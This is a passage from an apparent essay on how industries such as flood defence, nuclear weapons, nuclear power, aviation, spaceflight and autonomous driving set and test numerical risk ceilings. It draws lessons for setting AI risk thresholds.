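Suppose raising a dike by a metre costs 40 million guilders, a flood would cost 20 billion, the discount rate is 2%, and α is 2.6, so that each added metre makes floods about 13 times rarer. The best flood frequency is then about 1 in 65,000 per year. If the land behind the dike were worth ten times as much, the target would be ten times stricter. The present danger p₀ affects how much the country has to raise the dike, but it doesn't change the target.

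The Delta Committee chose a simpler target for the most heavily populated part of the coast, requiring dikes there to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Even that took a lot of extrapolation, because high-water measurements covered less than a century.

Since 2017, Dutch law has set standards for the probability of a flood, including floods caused by dikes that give way below the design water level. Each stretch of dike has its own standard, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 per year. Planners generally used the strictest result from three tests. The first limits the yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for anyone living behind the dikes. The second tightens the standard where many people could die at once, which the American health objectives don't account for. The third tightens it where a cost-benefit calculation like van Dantzig's supports doing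 so.

The method has two problems when applied to AI. First, p* shrinks towards zero as V, the value placed on the loss, grows, so counting future generations causes the same trouble here as it did with Russell's limit. Second, α is unknown for AI. Dutch engineers could estimate from tide records how much rarer a flood becomes with another metre of dike, but nobody has a comparable estimate for another month of AI testing. Without one, the calculation cannot be used to decide when to stop testing.

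### Nuclear weapons: a number that physics has to meet

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of atomic energy matters, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion before a weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. In normal conditions, the chance that faulty components set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a million per accident.

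The storage limit covers a weapon's whole lifetime because storage is a continuous exposure, while the accident limit applies to each accident because a crash is a single event. The two limits imply similar total risks. The US had about 30,000 warheads at the time, and at one in a billion each, the chance that any of them would ever explode in normal conditions was at most 3 in 100,000. The Pentagon later listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the accident limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would also have been about 3 in 100,000.

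Testing such numbers directly would have meant crashing around a million bombs, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories instead designed weapons that an accident would disable. They put the parts that trigger the detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The only way through is a "strong link", a switch that closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier they placed a "weak link", a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor that stops working at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link fails well before the strong link does, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier gives way.

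This means engineers need to know the temperatures at which two components fail, which they can measure in an oven, and whether the components sit close enough together to heat up at the same time. They can do this without a count of past accidental explosions. The remaining doubt is mostly about accidents that nobody pictured, such as a crash that breaks the barrier before the fire starts. The number is still a judgement about what would be rare enough, but it gave designers a reason to look for a mechanism, where a looser limit might have let them rely on careful handling.

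An AI developer could use similar reasoning for a model on a computer with no connection to the outside world, because that isolation doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It's hard to see an equivalent for a model sold to millions of people, since they need a connection to use it. No one has found a part of a neural network that reliably fails before the safeguards do.

### The UK: two limits and a duty in between

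British regulators compared risks too, but they set both an upper limit and a level below which risks are "broadly acceptable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety, published these thresholds in 1988 in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, after a public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell. It set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, which it judged to be about the most that workers in dangerous jobs accept. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, because they don't choose to live with a plant's risks or get paid for them. The "broadly acceptable" level is one in a million per year.

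Most decisions fall between the two lines, where operators have to follow the ALARP rule. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by it. A new safety system that halved that risk for 40 years would save 0.05 lives a year, or two in total. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million. A company that only compared costs with benefits would refuse to pay £6 million for the system. Under ALARP it has to pay unless the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator sets that threshold at three times the benefit, the company has to spend up to £12 million.

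In practice, operators rarely do this calculation for every decision. They first have to show that they follow established good practice, and they calculate only where it doesn't cover the decision. Behrens and Özcan's comparison of several industries, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describes a British system in which numbers matter less and the nuclear regulator judges each plant's safety case individually. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough.

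Unlike the other methods, ALARP lets a regulator ask why an AI developer has not adopted a safeguard that its competitors use, without knowing the absolute frequency of catastrophe. But good practice has to exist first. In a young industry where all the companies do too little, matching the others would be weak evidence that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

American nuclear policy has moved the other way. The NRC's 1982 draft goals would have required the risk to society to be as low as reasonably achievable, but the Commission dropped the phrase in 1983. Under the 1983 version, nobody had to look for further worthwhile improvements once a plant met the numerical objectives. A separate rule still required operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports that the NRC proposed removing that rule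 in July 2026. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said the change would make regulation clearer without lowering the standard of safety.

### Which numbers are binding

People who propose ceilings for AI often cite these figures as if they were all legal limits, but few of them are.

| Number | Status |
|---|---|
| US reactors: 0.1% of background risk | Policy goal |
| US reactors: 1 in 10,000 for core damage, 1 in 100,000 for large early release | Staff guidelines |
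| Aircraft: one in a billion per flight hour | Accepted way to meet a legal requirement that states no number |
| Dutch dikes: 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 per year | Legal standards, with compliance due by 2050 |
| US nuclear weapons: one in a billion, one in a million | Requirement on designers of new weapons |
| UK: 1 in 10,000 and one in a million per year | Guidance, alongside a binding ALARP duty |

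Even the binding numbers allow delay. When a dike reaches the Dutch value in the table, the authorities must start planning to strengthen it, but the minimum standard it must meet is somewhat looser. The 1968 weapon criteria applied to new designs, and older weapons without strong and weak links stayed in service for more than two decades.

For aircraft, US regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and forbid any single failure from causing one. The numerical target appears in guidance. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying. A few days earlier, the FAA had updated the binding regulations with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised how manufacturers assess different systems, including flight controls and engines. In practice,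 manufacturers treat the number as a requirement, because proposing another method means persuading the regulator to accept it. The ban on single failures is a useful additional safeguard, because a manufacturer cannot satisfy it with an optimistic failure rate.

Nuclear power's numbers are the most often misdescribed. In 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff that a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 was a "very useful" benchmark, but that uncertainties were still too large to use such objectives as licensing standards. NRC staff have since described the 1986 safety goal policy as "not a regulation". Behrens and Özcan nonetheless write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a frequency below 1 in 10,000.

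NRC staff still use the numbers to judge whether a proposed rule would improve safety substantially, which the agency must show before it can impose most upgrades on existing plants. A cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per year clearly counts as substantial. The NRC also expects a plant whose risk estimates are above the guidelines to propose only changes that lower its risk or leave it the same.

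The NRC staff's draft of Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any design, would have made the health objectives binding by requiring applicants to show that they met both. White, who works for a group that promotes advanced reactors, objected that this would in effect force every applicant to do a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where a simpler analysis could show the plant was safe. The commissioners rejected the requirement and asked for a more flexible one.

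The final rule, published in 2026, sets a firm limit on the radiation dose at the edge of the site in the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary. For other accidents, applicants must demonstrate safety using "comprehensive risk metrics". Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a think tank that favours nuclear power, criticizes the rule for mentioning the health objectives without adopting them and for never defining a single standard for what is safe enough. So after four decades of numerical goals, a company applying under the new rule must measure its risk, but the law still does not set the level it has to meet.

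## Have those numbers proved right?

A ceiling is the most risk somebody is willing to accept, so events can't prove it right or wrong, but they can contradict the estimates engineers make to show that a plant or an aircraft stays below it. Nuclear power has the longest public record of such estimates, starting with one that its sponsor partly disowned.

### The 1975 estimate

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Stephen Hanauer, one of its safety officials, supported the idea but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to a history from the American Nuclear Society. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost around $4 million.

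The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that its probabilities might be up to five times too high or too low. The executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites: either would kill 1,000 or more people in the US about once in a million years. It also said the team was unlikely to have missed an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

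Some members of Congress distrusted the summary, so the NRC asked seven outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the team's inability to quantify common causes, meaning single faults that disable several safeguards at once.

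Some errors overstated the risk. The team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as workers had done during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, agreed in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In a footnote, one member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could use it to show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than operating experience alone could establish.

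One rebuttal, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the 1975 estimate's average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also concluded that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13, in line with the reviewers' main complaint.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, and told staff they could use it to compare accident sequences or designs, but not as the principal basis for a regulatory decision.

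Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open after a routine disturbance, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had listed routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation paid them too little attention. The study had therefore identified the weaknesses behind the accident, whether or not its estimate of total risk was sound.

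The 1975 total is harder to judge, because the evidence against it weakened as the years passed without another core melt. By March 1979, American reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%, so the accident looked like strong evidence against the estimate. Siu and colleagues later counted about 3,840 reactor-years of American operation with no second core melt. At the same rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 17%, so a single melt is unremarkable.

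### Counting core melts around the world

Worldwide, the best-known core melts in power reactors are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares these with 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation up to the end of 2012. Counting the five reactors that melted gives a rate of 1 in 3,049 per reactor-year, and counting the three accidents gives 1 in 5,082.

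The total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, without another core melt. The table updates the rates and includes a longer and a shorter list of accidents.

| What is counted | Number | To the end of 2012 | At 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, including three smaller melts in France and East Germany | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 2,500 |
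| Reactors in the three best-known accidents | 5 | 1 in 3,049 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 5,082 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents, without Three Mile Island | 2 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row follows the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, which counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents. Very little radioactivity escaped at Three Mile Island, so it is reasonable to leave it out of a count of large radioactive releases, but a count of melted cores should include it.

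An estimate of how likely a given reactor is to melt down should count Fukushima three times, because all three reactors contributed operating years to the total. Raju argues for this and calls counting it once incorrect. Counting it once makes sense for estimating how often the world will face a nuclear accident. It is also safer for testing a risk model, because the usual statistical tests treat accidents as independent, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

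The tsunami also shows how a fault tree can go wrong if it treats failures as independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, exactly 12 of the 13 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The wave disabled 12 at once.

### Do the old designs count?

Raju compares the accident record with manufacturers' figures for new reactors. The French company Areva estimated the chance of core damage in its EPR design at about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year, and Westinghouse estimated about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials at India's state nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. At that last rate, the expected number of core damage accidents worldwide by the end of 2012 was 0.0015. Raju calculates that the chance that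 the true rate is that low is about 4 in 10^24.

The calculation is right, but manufacturers can object that none of the accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000. The record shows only that the world's past reactors, taken together, were much less safe than the new ones are supposed to be. Raju anticipates this objection. He reran the analysis with safety improving exponentially over time and found it virtually impossible to reconcile the record with the claimed rates. This is strong evidence against a claim of steady improvement, but weaker against a claim that a redesigned cooling system made one large difference. The evidence for that second claim is mostly the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

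A fairer test uses estimates for reactors that were already running. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. If that median had applied worldwide, the expected number of accidents by the end of 2012 would have been about 0.76. There were three, and the chance of at least three would have been roughly 4%. This suggests that the estimates were too low by a factor of about four worldwide. That is a serious error for anyone relying on a ceiling, but it is far smaller than the factor of thousands in the comparison with new designs.

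Siu and colleagues, who work for the NRC, reject even this comparison. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that all plants are "exchangeable", meaning effectively the same plant run under the same conditions. But designs, sites and operators differ, and owners have changed their plants in response to earlier accidents. Estimates for American plants of one broad type, the boiling-water reactor, differ by more than a factor of 10.

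Using only American experience removes much of this problem, but also most of the data. One melt in 3,840 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250, according to Siu and colleagues. The ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is within that range, so the American record cannot show whether US plants meet it.

Excluding old designs only after they fail is suspicious. Analysts can set aside Three Mile Island because operators now have better training, Chernobyl because the Soviet reactor had no proper containment, and Fukushima because the sea defences were too low. Each reason is sensible, but discounting every accident once its cause is known will always produce a clean record. A fairer rule would exclude a plant only if experts had put it in a separate class before its accident. That rule would probably exclude Chernobyl, since Western engineers already knew that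 Soviet designs were different. Fukushima is a harder case, because its reactors were General Electric designs similar to many in the US.

If repairs and lessons had made reactors much safer, the rate of accidents should also have fallen. Rose and Sweeting analysed past core melts after Fukushima and found little or no learning effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. But with so few accidents, even a large improvement would be hard to detect. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, and expected more than one somewhere in the world within a decade. There have been none in the nearly 5,000 reactor-years since 2012. At their estimated rate, the chance of that is about 28%, so the absence of core melts isn't much evidence against their estimate.

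### What defenders claim for the method

George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who was then an NRC commissioner, started the project that led to Siu and colleagues' report. Critics also complained that risk assessments had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues reply that such assessments help regulators find weak points and compare options in light of current knowledge, but do not make predictions.

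Good evidence supports this defence, including Three Mile Island and a French study which showed that core damage could, in some conditions, be about as likely when a reactor is at low power or shut down as when it is running normally. Analysts had largely ignored those periods, and the NRC responded by commissioning its own studies. Comparisons are also more trustworthy than totals. If an analyst estimates a plant's risk with and without an extra pump, many of the errors are the same in both estimates and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

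The estimates in the lower branches of the trees have also been fairly accurate. NRC researchers found that the failure rates analysts had assumed for components were generally consistent with operating records. Estimates for whole safety systems agreed reasonably well with the record in four of the five types compared, and the fifth had too little data to judge. Experts had been too pessimistic about some of the events that can start an accident. Pumps and valves of the same type behave much alike, so experience with one is good evidence about another.

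In 1975, Rasmussen's team estimated a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year across 100 reactors, and modern American assessments give the same figure. The match is weak evidence that the 1975 estimate was right, because that estimate did not include numbers for fires inside the plant or for earthquakes, which modern assessments include. Siu and colleagues call the agreement largely a coincidence.

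If an assessment isn't a prediction, however, an accident that analysts had rated as very unlikely doesn't show that they were wrong, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge. That is fair for one accident, but a regulator who compares the total with a ceiling is using it as an estimate of how often accidents will happen, and needs some way to find out if it is wrong. Siu and colleagues criticise people who call the totals meaningless. They also warn that the uncertainties span orders of magnitude, and that the published ranges usually cover errors in the inputs but not in the structure of the model.

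### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

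The record for solid-fuel rockets, the part that failed on Challenger, should have made the managers doubtful. Feynman cited 121 failures in about 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. If they meant it ought to be, they had presented a target as an estimate.

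Managers had also treated earlier flights as evidence that erosion of the boosters' rubber seals was acceptable, because hot gas had repeatedly eroded the seals without destroying a shuttle. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the engineers had been right.

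Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts applied their latest risk model to the shuttle as it was in earlier years. They put the risk of loss at about 1 in 10 per flight in the early years and about 1 in 90 by the end. These figures are a weak test of the method, because the analysts already knew how both shuttles had been lost. The early figure may also be too pessimistic, because at 1 in 10 the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss was only 8%.

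Risk analysis did better at finding weak points here too. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the shuttle's heat-protection tiles and found that about 15% of them accounted for about 85% of the risk. One of the main dangers was insulation falling from the fuel tank and damaging the tiles. Falling insulation led to the loss of Columbia 13 years later, although it hit panels of a different material on the front edge of the wing.

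### A laboratory in Kansas

The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. The virus spreads very easily among cattle and pigs, and Kansas has many cattle. A 2010 assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside within 50 years. Congress wanted a new assessment before construction went ahead, and in 2012 the department reported a chance of 0.11%.

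That is a change from about 1 in 42 per year to about 1 in 45,000, if the risk is spread evenly over the 50 years. The design had improved, but a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, did not accept that the improvements justified the new figure. It judged that the department had relied on over-optimistic and unsupported human error rates and had not dealt adequately with uncertainty.

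A little optimism can produce such a change. If an escape requires three people or systems to fail, and an analyst assumes each failure is ten times less likely, the estimated risk falls by a factor of 1,000, though no single assumption has to look absurd. To check the assumptions, a reviewer would need evidence about how often laboratory staff make each kind of mistake, but such evidence is scarce.

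Both figures appeared before the laboratory was built, so neither could be compared with its record. A rough comparison is the research site at Pirbright in England, where the virus escaped in 2007, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. One escape isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to look closely at an estimate of 1 in 45,000 per year.

### Why airliners are different

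Commercial aviation has by far the best safety record of these industries. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, according to IATA, their trade association. That record alone does not show that the one-in-a-billion calculations are accurate.

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues against this in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024). No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, and every test or model simplifies the real world in ways that engineers may not notice. He therefore attributes the industry's reliability mostly to experience. Manufacturers change designs slowly and reuse systems that have worked for decades. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, so rare faults show up, and investigators examine each crash closely enough for engineers to remove the cause. Calculations help with design,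 but on this view the service record justifies confidence in them.

Some accidents fit this account well. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight. Boeing's engineers had designed the fuselage so that a crack would open a small flap and release the pressure safely, but they had not anticipated that many tiny cracks would join up along a row of rivets. Downer argues that even careful engineers can make such mistakes, because some facts about a machine emerge only after years of use.

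The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer modifies a proven design. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react quickly to a false activation, so it didn't class this failure as catastrophic. As a result, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not stop the design. Two aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. By comparison, a failure condition exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit would cause about half a crash in a fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years.

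The main evidence against Downer's argument is that some new airliner types have been safe from the start. The Boeing 777, the company's first airliner with fully electronic flight controls, entered service in 1995 and had no fatal crash until 2013. Calculation and testing must have contributed to that, because the type had no service record of its own. Downer can reply that the 777's designers drew on decades of experience with similar engines, structures and controls. The 777 suggests that lessons can carry over to a new design, but it doesn't show how well calculation works in an industry without that history.

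Reactors lack most of the advantages Downer describes. Only a few hundred exist, spread across many designs and sites, and they accumulate experience far more slowly than airliners. People will also not tolerate a series of meltdowns as a way to learn. A ceiling for AI would face the same difficulty, and AI systems change far faster than reactors do.

### The American rule for new reactors

The NRC had to decide how much weight to give such numbers when it wrote Part 53, its new licensing rules for reactors. POWER's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024) reported that the commissioners rejected the staff's plan to make the health goals binding, and that in March 2024 they announced several changes they wanted before the draft went out for comment.

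The NRC received 158 comments on the revised draft and changed its proposal on the health goals again before finishing the rule (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). It announced the final version in March 2026, more than a year and a half before the legal deadline. The rule took effect on 29 April and is optional, so companies can still apply under the older rules (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, 2026).

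The final rule did not adopt the health goals, but it gave risk assessment a larger role. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment is now central to deciding which equipment counts as safety-critical and to planning for emergencies and security, whereas under the older rules it was mostly a supplement. This is close to how Apostolakis and other defenders would use it, except that applicants also propose the risk levels they intend to meet.

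A fixed limit might not have stopped many designs. Siu and colleagues reported core damage estimates for new reactors of between about 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25 million per year, 50 to 2,500 times lower than the NRC's existing guideline of 1 in 10,000. An applicant with such an estimate would pass a limit set at that guideline unless the NRC concluded that the estimate was at least 50 times too low, and a reactor that nobody has operated has no accident record to show that.

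## How low a failure rate can testing or argument establish?

The designer of a new reactor has no accident record, but could in principle run the reactor for a long time and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is

P(no failures in T hours) = e^(−λT)

When λT is 3, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is about 5%. So if the true rate were 3/T or worse, a test of T hours would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. After a test with no failures, engineers can take 3/T as a 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. The bound rises to 4.6/T at 99% confidence, or to 4.7/T at 95% confidence if the test produces one failure.

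Demonstrating a low failure rate this way takes a very long time. A ceiling of one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A ceiling of one in a million per year requires 3 million years. Even the American guideline for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, would require 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt. The world's power reactors have together run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with several melts. Ten thousand identical machines running at once could accumulate 3 billion hours in 34 years, but they would all have to stay unchanged for that long.

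### Two results on software

Engineers in older industries avoid such long tests by measuring the failure rates of individual parts and combining them in a fault tree. This works less well for software, because software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever an input triggers a flaw that was there from the start. In 1993, two pairs of researchers worked out how little testing can establish about rare failures of this kind.

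*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a flight computer that should fail no more than once in a billion 10-hour flights. If the computer only just met that standard, engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than 10 copies.

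Developers also fix the flaws they find, but predicting a program's reliability by extending the trend still leads to impractically long testing times. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight standard, and finding the 23rd flaw alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last flaw ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The waits are so long because testing tends to find the flaws that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one.

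Systems that make few decisions and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a program handles one input a day, and testers can test each one in a tenth of a second, they could reach the flight standard in about 16 months. This doesn't help with flight computers, which handle 10 inputs a second or more. Testers also have to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

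Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the other side. They asked how long a program that has not failed yet is likely to go on without failing. For an observer who starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible, the answer after T clean hours is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

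When t equals T, the probability is one half, so 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of 1,000 more. The chance of another million hours without failure is only about 1 in 1,000. After the first 1,000 hours, the observer can be 95% sure of no failure only for about the next 53 hours. This agrees with the rule of three, because the same observer is also 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/T.

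Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could make up the difference. If a development method has succeeded 10 times out of 10, an observer with no earlier opinion should still give it a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Some designers have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among the outputs. In experiments, these versions failed together more often than independent ones would, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Combining this evidence would justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

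Aviation and nuclear regulators responded differently to the difficulty of estimating software failure rates. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour leaves out software faults because, according to the industry's guidance on airborne software, no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. The guidance prescribed careful development practices instead. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Designers who needed a lower figure had to add a separate safeguard. The British approach is more useful for setting a ceiling because it keeps software in the calculation, with a number that testers can check. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 representative tests without a failure.

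Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate enormous numbers of tests, but the simulator might be unrealistic, or the program that checked the outputs might be wrong. They also denied ever having set a universal limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testers can establish. That depends on the system and the evidence about it, so a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system may support a much stronger claim than an air traffic control network.

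### Counting miles

Self-driving cars come closest of any AI systems to having a checkable limit. They do one job, people already measure the death rate from human driving, and accidents are frequent enough to count. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the formula behind the rule of three to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

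That minimum assumes no deaths. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test for them. Waymo had driven more than 20 million test miles by 2020, which is more than enough to compare injury rates but only a fourteenth of the minimum for deaths.

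Deaths along the way raise the minimum. The same statistics give these distances for showing that cars are no deadlier than human drivers:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

This table helps interpret a company's driverless mileage in 2026. A fleet with 150 million miles and no deaths would show only that its death rate is below 2 per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate. There could still be strong evidence that it injures fewer people than human drivers do, which would make fewer deaths likely. But it could cause fewer injuries without causing fewer deaths if the software's rare mistakes are unusually severe.

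Adding up miles also treats them all as comparable. Over several years, a company replaces its software many times and expands into new cities. In most early testing, a trained driver was ready to take over, so those miles are weaker evidence of what the car would have done alone. The human benchmark is uncertain too, because it includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Leaving them out would lower the human death rate and increase the required distance. One of the researchers who later refined Kalra and Paddock's analysis still defended such calculations in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, because assuming that nothing changes gives the best possible case, and some companies' claims fail even then.

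A footnote in the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, for vehicles entering the market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. At 25 miles per hour, this limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate for human drivers.

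By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that. Most fully automated vehicles can enter the EU market only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 10 hours a day, they would need five and a half years to reach that total. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap, starting with automated parking, but did not change the footnote. Authorities therefore approve a vehicle without direct evidence about deaths. They test it in selected traffic situations, assess the manufacturer's safety concept, and require the manufacturer to report on the vehicles in service.

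### How much prior evidence can shorten the test

By the time a car goes on the road, its developers know more about its safety than that it hasn't crashed yet. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference to take such earlier evidence into account without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors could justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the parts of the prior they made up can determine the result.

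With the conservative method, an assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its engineering goal". The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence at the end. When there are no failures, this worst case is easy to describe. There is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal g, and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than the limit c that the assessor wants to claim. A car that only just breaks the limit is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. If θ is the prior confidence, the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is approximately

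n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (c − g)

The 19 comes from the 95% confidence level, which means odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set c to the human death rate and g to a hundredth of it.

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

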